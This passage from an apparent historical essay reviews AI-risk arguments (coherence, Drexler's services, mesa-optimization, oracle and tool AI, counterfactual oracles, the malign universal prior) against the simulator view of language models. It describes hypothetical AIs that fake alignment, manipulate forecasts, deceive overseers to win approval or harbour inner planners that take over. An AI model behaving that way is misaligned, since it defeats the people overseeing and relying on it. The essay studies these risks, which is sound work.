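Two months after Shah's post, Richard Ngo (2019) asked in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* what it would mean for observed behaviour to be coherent. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, coherence is a property of someone's preferences at one moment, among outcomes of which only one will happen. But the argument about AI concerns what a machine does over time. Ngo tried two ways of extending the concept to such behaviour.

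His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may simply prefer histories that contain a round trip. Shah's point was that no behaviour could then count as incoherent. If outcomes are states of the world at an instant, the round trip looks like a money pump, since it ends where it began. Ngo found this version unsatisfactory too, partly because the traveller never returns to the same state. By the end the traveller is older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the journey. Calling the two states the same requires a human judgement about which differences matter.

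Judging outcomes only by the state of the world at a single moment would also rule out sensible goals. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, and there may be no single moment when the world contains enough evidence to show whether this has happened. A musician who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

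Ngo accepted part of the older argument. He thought a sufficiently intelligent AI was unlikely to change its goals much, because a system good at achieving a goal has a strong reason to keep it. But he recommended abandoning formal coherence as a way of predicting behaviour and using Shah's looser notion of goal-directedness, which explicitly depends on human judgement. He later added a note saying that he was no longer confident in the two definitions but still stood by the general argument.

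By February 2019, two critics had shown that the mathematics allowed for powerful systems without goals, but neither gave a text predictor as an example. Showing that a maximizer isn't inevitable is much easier than saying what people will build instead, and the simulator view is mainly about what they will build.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to building a single agent in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing some kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover everything people want done, including AI research itself. Such a system could supply agents as one class of product, but progress in AI does not require them.

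Drexler disputed the assumption that an AI would be a single goal-directed agent. He argued that rationality conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's are so weak that trivial agents satisfy them, and that a collection of rational agents needn't behave as one agent with one utility function. Rewards in reinforcement learning are signals for adjusting a program, he added, and the trained program needn't seek them. He also used one of Bostrom's theses against another. If any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then high intelligence can go with a small, bounded goal that gives little reason to seize resources.

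Of the five claims, Drexler's report came closest to the fourth, that ordinary machine learning would produce a simulator before anyone built a goal-directed superintelligence. Drexler thought that strongly self-modifying agents would most likely emerge in a world where other systems already provided general, superintelligent-level capabilities. This matches only the half of the claim that says goal-directed superintelligence would come second. He also argued that broad knowledge of the world can improve a narrow service like translation without making it unsafe, and noted that translation systems already learned from open-ended collections of text.

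However, Drexler expected general intelligence to come first from combining many focused systems, whereas GPT-3 was a single model that took its task from the prompt. The third claim, that one predictor would produce characters with conflicting goals, has no obvious place in his scheme, which is meant to get work done without anything like a character. Some of his reasons for optimism also don't carry over to base models. A translation service has a bounded task because its makers chose one, while a base model will continue any text it gets.

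### Learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019), published four months after GPT-2 came out, became the standard account of how a trained system could come to have a goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because somebody designed it to, but it doesn't look for ways to do so. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They thought that an image classifier generally isn't an optimizer, even though training has made it very accurate.

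Training might still produce a network that searches internally. Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer, and pointed out that its objective could differ from the one its programmers used in training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. It might learn to look for doors or to look for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent that learned to look for red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture.

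The paper addresses two main questions: when a trained system will be an optimizer, and what its objective will then be. It devotes about six pages to the first and about seventeen to the second, including a long discussion of systems that pretend to share the training objective. So it does consider whether a trained system would have a goal, but it mostly discusses what that goal would be.

Where Hubinger and colleagues did discuss whether, they suggested that capable systems would be pulled towards search. They offered a simple model of this. Training has a total amount P of optimization to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. It can tune the system's responses directly, but then it has to divide the effort among all N. Or it can spend an amount f(x) on giving the system an internal search that contributes x in every situation. The total for each situation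 is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest. To see how the model behaves, let P be 100 and let f(x) be x². With two kinds of situation, the best x is 1. With ten it is 5, and with twenty it is 10, which uses up the entire budget. The more varied the task, the more it pays to build a searcher. The paper called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. If one takes it seriously, a text predictor is a prime candidate for mesa-optimization, because little is more varied than what people write.

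One paragraph comes very close to the simulator view. It suggests that predicting human behaviour might require something similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives for making one decision over another", and that modelling humans could help with any task whose training data humans generated, even if the task isn't explicitly about them. This is nearly the first claim, that predicting human text well requires modelling the people who wrote it, and it gets the lowest grade of anticipation. The distinction between a system's purpose and its goal also covers part of the second claim, since a network whose purpose is to predict needn't have any goal.

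Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network able to reason about other people's goal-seeking could use the same mechanisms to pursue its own objective. They also warned that a mesa-optimizer is the network itself, not a subagent inside it. A network that models a hundred people with incompatible motives, and writes as any of them on request, is hard to describe in these terms because it contains plenty of goal-seeking but may have no objective beyond the one its designers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network that searches internally would also have a coherent objective, and said in a footnote that this assumption needed further work.

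### Where the assumption came from

People writing about AI risk mostly assumed an agent, and Drexler pointed this out before GPT-2. He wrote in the opening sentence of his January 2019 report that studies of superintelligence had "typically posited" something that plays the role of a mind in a rational, utility-directed agent. In 2022, Janus gave three reasons for this focus: there were theoretical grounds for thinking agents dangerous, reinforcement learning seemed to be the way to general AI, and agents are useful.

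The coherence theorems explain less of this assumption than the amount of debate about them suggests. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about the goals of future AI before Omohundro argued that every advanced system would acquire coherent ones. The timing isn't decisive, because the theorems date from the 1940s and both men could have had them in mind. Better evidence comes from Bostrom's paper, where he rejected the strong conclusion from money pumps but still assumed a goal-directed agent. The coherence argument gave people who already thought of AI in terms of goals a reason to think they had no alternative.

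Reinforcement learning came too late to have started the assumption, but it probably did a lot to sustain it. In 2013 the London company DeepMind presented DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, came out that June and used the example of a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and played better. People drawing lessons from Go could easily have concluded that predicting people was a stage to leave behind. Even in mid-2019, Hubinger and colleagues said they largely focused on reinforcement learning.

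Alternatively, these writers may have known that agents were only one kind of AI and studied them because they were the most dangerous kind. This explanation fits Bostrom, who was pointing out "potential dangers in building such an agent" and made few claims about how likely anyone was to build one. It doesn't fit Omohundro, who predicted at a 2008 conference that almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those under discussion there, would converge on the same architecture.

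The usefulness of agents was a good reason to expect that people would eventually want to build them, and Drexler took it seriously enough to argue at length that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". But it was little help in predicting what people would manage to build first. Someone could be right that companies would pay for agents and still be surprised that the first widely capable system was a text predictor.

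Janus also suggested that powerful predictors were harder to think about because they lacked a name. This has some merit, since a pure predictor isn't intelligent by Omohundro's definition and has only part of what Bostrom's requires. But Solomonoff had precisely defined the ideal predictor decades earlier, and people who knew Hutter's work had words for it. As Janus acknowledged, the lack of a name may have been as much a result of neglect as a cause of it.

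A less discussed influence is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both warned readers at length not to expect human motives in a machine. This was good advice about machines whose goals somebody has to write by hand, but it may have made it harder to imagine a predictor trained on human writing. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI that cared only about paperclips or digits of pi than one with human-like values, which is plausible when the goals are written by hand. A predictor trained on human writing needs no extra work to produce a character with recognizably human motives, because the text is full of them, while a convincing paperclip maximizer depends on somebody having written about one. Bostrom did discuss machines that inherit human motives, but only through a detailed copy of a human brain.

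Later statements by these writers help only a little. Yudkowsky told the interviewer Lex Fridman in March 2023 that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would scale to. Consistent with this, a reader's summary posted under Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* said that Yudkowsky still doubted that current machine learning would lead to general AI. Both remarks concern the fourth claim. They suggest that he had underrated how far prediction would go, but they don't show whether he had ever considered what a very good predictor would be like. Shah wrote the 2018 post while doubting that deep reinforcement learning would lead to general AI. He later gave it a better chance and so, perhaps unexpectedly, came to think goal-directed systems more likely.

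This literature mostly studied a single goal-directed agent, but saying that its writers believed AI would take that form goes too far. Yudkowsky stressed that possible minds vary enormously. Bostrom's theses apply only if there is an agent, and he imagined populations of software agents that copied and merged so freely that they might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. He made the absence of rivals an explicit condition of his most dramatic scenario, unlimited expansion into space, and said that competition would complicate it in ways nobody yet understood. Hubinger and colleagues began with two questions, one of which was whether a trained network would pursue anything at all. From 2007 onwards, some of the same people also argued about machines that would only answer questions or display options.

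## Oracle AI and tool AI, 2007 to 2016

The best-known alternative to a goal-directed agent was a machine that would only answer questions. If a superintelligence is dangerous because of what it does, people could ask it for advice and do everything else themselves. People were discussing the idea by December 2005, when members of SL4, an early mailing list on AI risk, argued in the thread *Re: Passive AI* about who should get to question such a machine. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later debate, credits Bostrom with the name "oracle".

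### The oracle and its relatives

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom defined an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They wanted a way to live with a superintelligence whose goals might be flawed. Their oracle is therefore a potentially dangerous agent restricted to answering questions, and much of the paper is about how to control it.

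Two years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* put the oracle among four "castes" of AI. Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten illustrates some of the differences with global warming. An oracle asked how to stop it gives you a plan and waits for the next question. A genie carries out a command, such as sending an angry letter to the coal industry, and waits for another. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and would work on global warming for as long as it took, without further instructions. A tool is ordinary software made much more capable. It might compare the costs of a hundred climate policies without aiming to bring any of them about.

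The simplest oracle in *Superintelligence* answers only yes or no. A more flexible one accepts any question and ranks the possible true answers by how well they fit the question. "In Paris", "on Earth" and "north of the equator" are all true answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and choosing among them requires some idea of what the questioner wants to know. Bostrom thought that anyone who could build a fully general oracle could probably also build an AI with a decent understanding of human intentions. His view is close to the first of the five claims, that predicting human text requires modelling people. But an oracle models the person asking in order to be useful to them, and it considers only true answers.

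### One question, two machines

Suppose someone with a cold believes that antibiotics cure colds and asks a health forum how many days to take the ones left over from last year. The belief is wrong, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria.

An oracle would answer that the writer should take none, and a good one would explain why. It would take the mistaken belief into account only to understand the question.

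A simulator has to continue the text. If the post breaks off in the middle, the simulator continues as the writer, perhaps with "last time I took them for a week and it worked". If the post is complete, it writes a reply from a forum user. Suppose the correct reply is to take none, but only four in ten replies say so and the other six recommend some number of days. An oracle-like model that puts 99% on the correct reply has an average penalty of 2.77, against 0.67 for a model that matches these frequencies. Training on this forum would therefore make the oracle-like model less truthful.

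The simulator still needs accurate information about antibiotics, because otherwise it couldn't predict the four replies that correct the writer. It would use the same information if the page had the heading "Ask our pharmacist". A user can therefore use a simulator much like an oracle by supplying a text in which well-informed people answer questions. Even then, the model predicts what experts would write, including their mistakes. If the context is a medical textbook from 1975, the model should predict that stomach ulcers will be attributed to stress and acid, even if the training text also includes the later discovery that bacteria cause most of them.

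An oracle gives a false answer either because it has made a mistake or because it is trying to deceive somebody, and the debate of the 2010s dealt at length with both. Its categories did not cover a simulator, which may give a false answer because that answer is the correct prediction.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute. The part on tools, which a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. If you don't like the route, you change the settings and get another. Karnofsky noted, as Shah later did, that any behaviour fits some utility function, but he argued that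 the program isn't trying to maximize anything and has no reason to trick you.

Karnofsky described both kinds of system as two-step instructions. A tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then displays the calculation. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. In nearly all existing software, a programmer could separate the steps and replace the second. In an earlier exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which GiveWell (2011) published, Karnofsky had sketched the tool as a short program. In simplified form it reads:

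```
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = utility(outcome)
report the action with the highest score
```

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents in a box or agents with a carefully designed wish to be helpful, whereas a tool would have no wishes. He thought the tool should be the "default picture" of how general AI would work. He also complained that the Singularity Institute assumed AI would be an agent, and gave Omohundro's definition of AI as an example. Drexler's better-known version of this complaint came almost seven years later.

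Several of these points fit a base model well. It has no overarching aim, its training data are fixed, and it does nothing until somebody runs it. To people who feared that a tool would go out and collect dangerous data, Karnofsky replied that it takes its data as given. He also expected general AI to arrive first as a tool, which covers part of the fourth claim, about the order of inventions.

Karnofsky's reasons for trusting a tool carry over less well to language models. He saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery from a program without motives, but a base model given the first half of a fraudster's email will write the other half, and the result can cheat a reader even if the model has no motive to deceive. He also expected a tool to be transparent. A programmer can look up the score Google Maps gives each route, but a language model scores tokens, and the computation behind those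 scores is spread across billions of parameters. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to general AI might have no tool mode, such as copying and enhancing a human mind without understanding it. A network that learns from human writing is closer to that exception than to Google Maps in this respect.

A base model corresponds most closely to the line of the program that begins with "outcome". Tallinn had remarked that this line left out a lot of detail. But Karnofsky's argument depended on the rest of the program, because a tool is useful when it ranks actions by how well they serve the user's goal. The dispute that followed was mostly about whether this ranking was safe.

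### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky had already argued in his 2008 essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering questions only seems separable from having goals. When you tell a stranger the time, you do it because you want to answer, even if you don't notice wanting anything. You also rely on having bought a watch and having learned, as a baby, to turn your head. An AI would likewise need goals to decide which facts to gather and which lines of thought to follow, because useful answers are a tiny fraction of everything it could output.

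Yudkowsky made this more concrete in his June 2012 reply to Karnofsky, using Rubik's Cube as an example. Mathematicians took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that did better than humanity on problems like this couldn't just score a list of options, because the list would be far too long. It would have to do original research and write new programs. Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes from this search, whoever carries out the plan afterwards.

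Yudkowsky also thought that displaying the result was harder than it sounds. A user may be unable to check a plan that consists of a DNA sequence, so the designers would want explanations that people could understand. The program would then choose what to tell people partly by how they would react. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader, Viliam Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the machine replies that death is certain and near. The patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. In *Tools versus agents*, another response to Karnofsky, Armstrong imagined asking a tool how to prevent human suffering. One of its plans was to cure all diseases and another was to kill everyone. He warned that the summary of a bad plan might leave out exactly what people would object to.

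Yudkowsky disagreed with a commenter who suggested that any sufficiently advanced tool would be indistinguishable from an agent, and he accepted that tools might be somewhat safer. But he claimed that designing a safe tool would take much the same expertise as designing a safe agent. He also pointed out that neither the founders of AI research nor science-fiction writers had seen tools as the obvious answer, and that much software acts without a person's approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mix.

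The argument's central step doesn't hold for a system that only continues text, because training doesn't select outputs for their effects. A base model asked for the cheapest cure writes what tends to follow such a question, perhaps a list of home remedies. It would give Bur's answer only if someone were likely to write it.

The argument still applies in two cases. First, to predict the moves that follow "Here is the shortest solution to this cube", a model has to find the solution, so a very low penalty on such texts would require real search inside the model. Second, users can add the missing selection themselves. If someone generates a thousand business plans with a language model, has another program estimate the profit from each, and keeps the one with the highest estimate, they have rebuilt Karnofsky's loop. The selected plan could easily be one that makes money by cheating customers.

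### Gwern on why tools lose to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen accepted in 2016 that tools might be safer, but argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people wouldn't stick with them, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes half the time of every decision in a trading firm, even infinitely fast software can only double the firm's speed unless the person is removed. Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would usually prefer to be at the destination without driving there. Another essay, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that a tool looking for the best plan would often recommend using itself, because it may be the most capable resource its owner has.

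Gwern's more original argument was that acting makes a system better at learning, while a tool can only give its best guess from the data it already has. Suppose you want to find a material's melting point, which lies somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within about one degree. Testing random temperatures would take on the order of a thousand tries. If you start at 500 degrees and use each result to halve the remaining range, you can finish in ten. The same applies to choosing which examples to study and how long to think about each. Gwern's example from AI was AlphaGo, which became superhuman only through self-play.

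The economic argument has held up well for language models. The If Anyone Builds It page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion to a recent book on AI risk, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because it makes business sense. But the companies began doing this after they had capable predictors, and the learning argument would have led a reader to expect the opposite order.

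Gwern's argument went wrong because he underrated what passive data can contain. He described a robot arm that learns from recordings of random movements, which would probably include no successful grip. But with human writing, somebody has already run the ten tests and published the melting point, so a system that only reads benefits from experiments that other people chose. Gwern came close to this point when he said that random Go positions would teach a program far less than positions from human games. He may still be right about the long run, because a passive predictor can't learn what nobody has found out and written down, unless it can work it out from what people have written.

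The essay also discusses neural networks that generate text by predicting the next character. Gwern used them to show that adding a search for high-scoring sequences, or training with rewards, gives better results than prediction alone. Gwern therefore treated a small forerunner of GPT-3 as something to improve by making it more like an agent. Gwern has revised the essay many times, and a remark about how well GPT-3 imitates agents through prediction alone is a later addition, so it doesn't count as foresight.

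### Answers that make themselves true

The part of this literature most relevant to the second claim concerns whether a predictor would try to influence what it predicts. In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, divided oracles without explicit goals into advisors, question-answerers and predictors. His predictors take in data and give probabilities for future data. He doubted there was any general way to build a powerful predictor that wouldn't show goal-seeking behaviour.

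Publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Imagine a bank that has a 10% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm. If a trusted oracle announces that failure is likely, they all withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99.9%. Forecasts of 10% and 99.9% are therefore both accurate, the first because it keeps customers calm and the second because it causes a panic. Under the penalty used to train language models, the average penalty is 0.33 for the 10% forecast and 0.008 for the 99.9% forecast, because a near-certainty is easier to predict. An oracle that chose its announcements to minimize the penalty would ruin the bank, without any ill will towards it. Bostrom worried more generally that an oracle might simplify the world to make questions easier. In Alexander's extreme version, an oracle turns the universe into uniform goo so that "uniform goo" is always the right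 answer.

As a solution, a commenter on Muehlhauser's article suggested that the predictor should occasionally, at random, output "no predictions today", and that its ordinary forecasts should describe what happens on those days. Others objected that once businesses and governments relied on the predictor, its forecasts might all describe the chaos that would follow if it made no prediction.

In a 2017 paper with Xavier O'Rorke, Armstrong developed a similar idea into what he called a counterfactual oracle. A device destroys a small, random share of the oracle's answers before anyone reads them. The oracle is scored only on those answers, by comparing them with what then happens. In the bank example, the customers have seen no forecast in those cases, so the best answer is 10%. The oracle can't tell in advance which answers people will read, so it gives readers 10% as well. It has no incentive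 to cause a panic, because a panic never improves its score.

Ordinary training on text has the same property without a device, because the text is fixed beforehand. A trained model could still cause a panic by generating a convincing report of a bank's collapse, but its training never rewarded it for doing so. This holds even if later training text includes people's reactions to the model's earlier output, because the penalty depends only on how well the model predicts those reactions, whether or not it caused them.

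Armstrong's design therefore contains the main reason behind the second claim, that scoring predictions only where they can't affect the outcome removes the incentive to influence it. The 2012 comment had the core of this eight years before GPT-3, and both deserve the lowest grade of anticipation for it. Neither applied it to a program trained on existing text, and both treated the absence of influence as something designers would have to arrange specially. (Steven Byrnes returned to the problem in 2019 with proposals for oracles based on self-supervised learning.)

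### Truth as the natural aim

The literature on oracles and tools made part of the simulator view easier to reach. It gave people practice in thinking about powerful systems that don't act and produced a serious analysis of when prediction turns into manipulation. In 2012, Karnofsky forecast general AI without goals, when the usual assumption was that it would have them.

It also made the third claim, about characters with different goals, harder to see. Bostrom's castes classify a system by what it does for the person in charge of it. People in the debate assumed that the output is addressed to that person, so the natural questions were whether it is true and safe to follow. But a base model's output may be one stranger's reply to another, and it makes little sense to ask whether the model meant it sincerely. Someone who thought about a text predictor in these categories would probably have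 seen an unreliable oracle, and would have wanted to correct its false answers before asking why they varied so much with the wording of the question.

Most of these writers were asking what people should build, and truthfulness is a sensible thing to want from a machine that gives advice. They weren't claiming that a machine would become truthful by itself. But a system trained on human writing needs some further step to make it truthful, and writers who started with truthful machines had little reason to consider what such a system would be like before that step.

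Muehlhauser's predictor came nearest to a simulator, because it was defined in terms of data rather than truth. Given a few million forum posts, it would have to predict what both the mistaken cold sufferer and the pharmacist would write. But the people discussing it in 2012 had other uses in mind, such as predicting stock prices, arms races and a third world war.

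## Predictors that simulate people, 2008 to 2016

Stock prices, arms races and wars all depend on what people decide to do, so a machine that predicts them has to predict people. To do that accurately, it has to represent people's goals somehow. A predictor with no goals of its own could therefore contain models of people who have them. Between 2008 and 2016, a few writers on AI risk thought hard about this possibility, mostly because it worried them.

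### Models that might be persons

Yudkowsky's essay *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008) suggested that an AI's most accurate model of a person might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. He compared predicting people to predicting planets. Early astronomers used circles upon circles that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers simulated a simplified version of each planet from moment to moment, which worked so well that they could deduce the existence of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Yudkowsky expected an AI that tried to predict people to move toward simulation in the same way. If it used a detailed enough simulation of Yudkowsky to predict his answer to "Are you conscious?", the simulated Yudkowsky would say yes, for much the same reasons as the real one.

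This would be a moral problem even if the AI worked perfectly. A predictor that is unsure what someone is like considers many hypotheses and drops those that fit badly. Dropping one does no harm if it is just a frequency for the word "sir", as in the example of the unsigned letters, but it might amount to killing somebody if the hypothesis is a conscious model of a writer. Yudkowsky imagined an AI doing this to trillions of people while making ordinary guesses.

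Yudkowsky wanted a test that would output 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so that a 0 would guarantee that a model wasn't a person. Such a test could be useful even if it sometimes output 1 for things that weren't people. A test that always output 1 would meet the requirement, but it would forbid every model, and he had nothing better to offer. One reader pointed out that the AI could still consider the forbidden hypotheses by reasoning abstractly about what such a person would do, without running the simulation.

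Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called the problem "mind crime" in 2014. One of his examples was a superintelligence that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology and destroys them when they are no longer useful.

Yudkowsky's essay gets the lowest grade of anticipation for the first of the five claims, that predicting human text well requires modelling the people behind it. The essay is about predicting behaviour in general, but it explicitly includes what people say. In both his version and Bostrom's, the simulated people are part of a goal-directed AI's picture of the world, and nobody outside the AI interacts with them. An early comment on the essay came closer to the idea of simulacra. The commenter noted that novelists already torture their characters, and predicted that unscrupulous editors would have AI authors do the same to virtual people detailed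 enough to suffer. This anticipates people using an AI to produce characters on demand, although the AI in the comment is a capable author and nothing suggests it was trained only to predict.

### A goal defined by a simulated human

In April 2012 Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who later led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, proposed a use for a simulated person. The proposal concerned indirect normativity, Bostrom's name for specifying an AI's values by describing how to find them. *Indirect normativity*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tried to turn this into a precise mathematical definition. In outline, it works like this:

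1. Collect a large record of how one particular person responds to what they see and hear.
2. Use the universal prior, which weights all computable explanations of the record and favours simple ones, to define how this person would respond to anything else.
3. Describe an imaginary situation in which the person has a powerful computer and as much time as they want to think about what would be good, and at the end writes down a utility function.
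4. Give an AI the goal of maximizing whatever utility function the person would write down.

The AI only has to reason about how the simulation would turn out. Running it would be impossible, but one can often know something about the result of a calculation without doing it. For example, the last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, 7 to the power of 1,000 must end in 1, even though it has 846 digits. Similarly, an AI might conclude that the person wouldn't want everybody dead long before it could work out what else they would want.

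In this design, the predictor has no goals, the simulated person has human goals, and the AI adopts whatever goals the person decides on. This is close to the fifth claim, that people would get useful work from a predictor through its characters, because the simulated person does the moral philosophy that the programmers couldn't finish. But Christiano used the predictor only to write a definition and left the acting to a conventional maximizer. He didn't think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, though to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

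### Copying people and seeking their approval

In the following years Christiano looked for ways to do without the maximizer. The simplest is mimicry, in which the system predicts what a trusted person would do in its place and then does it. If the predictions are accurate, the system should be about as safe as the person. A base model works in much the same way when it continues an email that a careful engineer started, and its text reflects the engineer's aims as long as it predicts the engineer well.

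Christiano saw that a system that only imitates people would by default be at a disadvantage against one trained by reinforcement learning, which can discover methods no human would have tried. He therefore put more work into systems that do what a person would approve of. For example, many chess players can recognize that a grandmaster's move is strong when they see it, even if they would never have found it themselves. So a system that looks for moves such a player would approve of can play better than one that copies the player.

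Christiano called systems of this kind act-based, because the user's judgement applies to each action and the system has no long-term goal of its own. A discussion on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI safety, gives the example of the instruction "paint all the cars pink". A goal-directed agent might also paint the neighbours' cars. An act-based system would treat the instruction as evidence about which steps the user would approve of, and the user would care about the neighbours too. In an early comment on the idea, Daniel Dewey, who later worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, noted that users could make the same system behave like an oracle or a tool just by approving of that behaviour.

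*User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, a wiki page by Issa Rice, collects doubts about this approach. One is that choosing the action with the highest approval is still a kind of maximizing. Another is that the easiest way to win approval may be to deceive the person giving it. Christiano's answers included using approval to guide the system's internal decisions as well as its outward ones, and having someone much more capable than the system judge it. A harder doubt was that if the best way to predict the user's approval involves a planner inside the system, that planner might have its own goals and eventually take over.

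### Worlds inside the universal prior

The most extreme version of this worry concerns the universal prior itself. In 2016 Christiano argued that anyone who relied on it for important decisions might get predictions chosen by the inhabitants of another universe. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu explained the argument and added examples and rough numbers.

Several programs could fit the data on what someone has typed and predict what they will type next. One simulates the person and the room they are sitting in. Another simulates the entire universe from its beginning and reads off what the person types. This second program takes much longer to run, but the universal prior favors shorter programs regardless of running time, and the early universe may take less code to describe than a room on Earth. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate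 ours and output what the person types.

The third program can be the shortest even though it is roundabout. Xu's example is a version of the Python programming language in which every character must be written ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program with 1,000 characters outside quotation marks would grow to 10,000. But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as a program. Writing "exec" takes 40 characters, and the original program can follow in quotation marks at its normal length. For almost any long program, the shortest version in the new language is therefore an old program inside an "exec" command. Likewise, the shortest description of our data might involve simulating somebody else's universe.

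Christiano's argument then has six steps:

1. The universal prior includes every program, and some very short ones simulate whole universes. Xu guessed that 16 bytes might be enough for the rules of a simple grid world called the Game of Life, a starting pattern, and a rule for reading the output.
2. In some of these universes, intelligent life evolves and spreads.
3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is a short program. They realize that it therefore has a lot of weight in the universal prior, which somebody elsewhere might be using to make decisions.
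4. They work out where a short program would be likely to read its output, such as one cell of the grid at regular intervals, and take control of that place.
5. They use it to output the data that the other civilization has been observing. Programs that predict these data wrongly lose their weight, but theirs keeps it.
6. When an important decision comes up, they output the prediction that leads to the result they want.

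The inhabitants have to compete with the honest program, which simulates our universe and reads off the data. Each bit saved in a program's length doubles its relative weight, and the honest program needs many bits to pick out one keyboard in a whole universe. The inhabitants can also choose which universes to target. If they target only the one in a million that uses a version of the prior favourable to them, they can put a million times as much weight there, which is worth 20 bits. If they target one in a billion, the gain is 30 bits. Concentrating on the one decision in a thousand that matters adds another 10 bits, for a total advantage of 30 to 40 bits, or a factor of between a billion and a trillion. Xu's numbers are guesses, but they show why the inhabitants might get more weight than the honest program.

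The manipulating program specifies only physics and a place to read the output. The inhabitants decide how long to predict correctly before they start cheating, so the switch doesn't make the program longer.

### The computability objection

The inhabitants can influence only the exact universal prior, which nobody uses because no computer can calculate it. They live inside computer programs, so they can't calculate it either, or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. They can study civilizations that use a practical approximation. But people who need an answer soon will choose an approximation that favours fast programs, and a program that has to run a universe for billions of years before it outputs anything would get almost no weight in it.

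Defenders of the argument reply that the inhabitants don't need to calculate the prior. An expert on a panel of ten can guess which signals of trustworthiness a government will look for, and exploit them, without simulating the government. Very crude approximations can also work. Some chess programs choose good moves while treating everything after the first few moves as random. Limiting the prior to a finite list of programs that are sure to finish would make it computable, and some of those programs would still contain universes with clever inhabitants.

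Critics answer that a small approximation can change the result completely. The layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing is very thin, but a calculation that leaves it out gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. The two sides haven't settled whether the approximation here matters that much. The fourth step is also disputed, because the inhabitants can't observe which parts of their world the program outputs, so their guesses might be no better than chance. Christiano thinks they could control many likely places at once, which would be enough.

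The argument seems reasonably strong for the ideal prior but weak for any machine people might build. GPT-3 uses roughly 350 billion multiplications and additions to predict a token, far too few to simulate a universe. Some people who accept the argument for the ideal prior doubt that it matters for systems based on language models.

### Characters and manipulators

The agents in Christiano's argument are easy to confuse with simulacra because both are agents inside a predictor that has no goals, but their goals affect the output differently. If a predictor has read all of Alice's emails and she is trying to sell her car, the emails it predicts will praise the car because the real Alice would praise it. Her goal shows up in the text as part of an accurate prediction. A civilization manipulating the predictor would also write convincing emails from Alice, until one of them could decide something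 the civilization cared about. Its own goal would show up only then, in an email the real Alice wouldn't have written.

A simulacrum is thus part of what the model predicts, while Christiano's civilization is part of how the predictor works. Next-token training pushes the model towards Alice's goals wherever they help to explain her emails. It works against a manipulator's goals whenever they cause a wrong prediction during training, but it can't penalize an error that hasn't happened yet. Alice's goals also come from text she wrote, whereas the manipulators' goals evolved in a universe that the training data doesn't mention.

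Yudkowsky's simulated people are closer to simulacra, since they exist to match real people. He also worried about the other kind. According to Arbital, he advised against letting any but the safest AI think about distant civilizations in much detail, because it might end up containing a model of a hostile superintelligence.

### Must a predictor of planners be built to plan?

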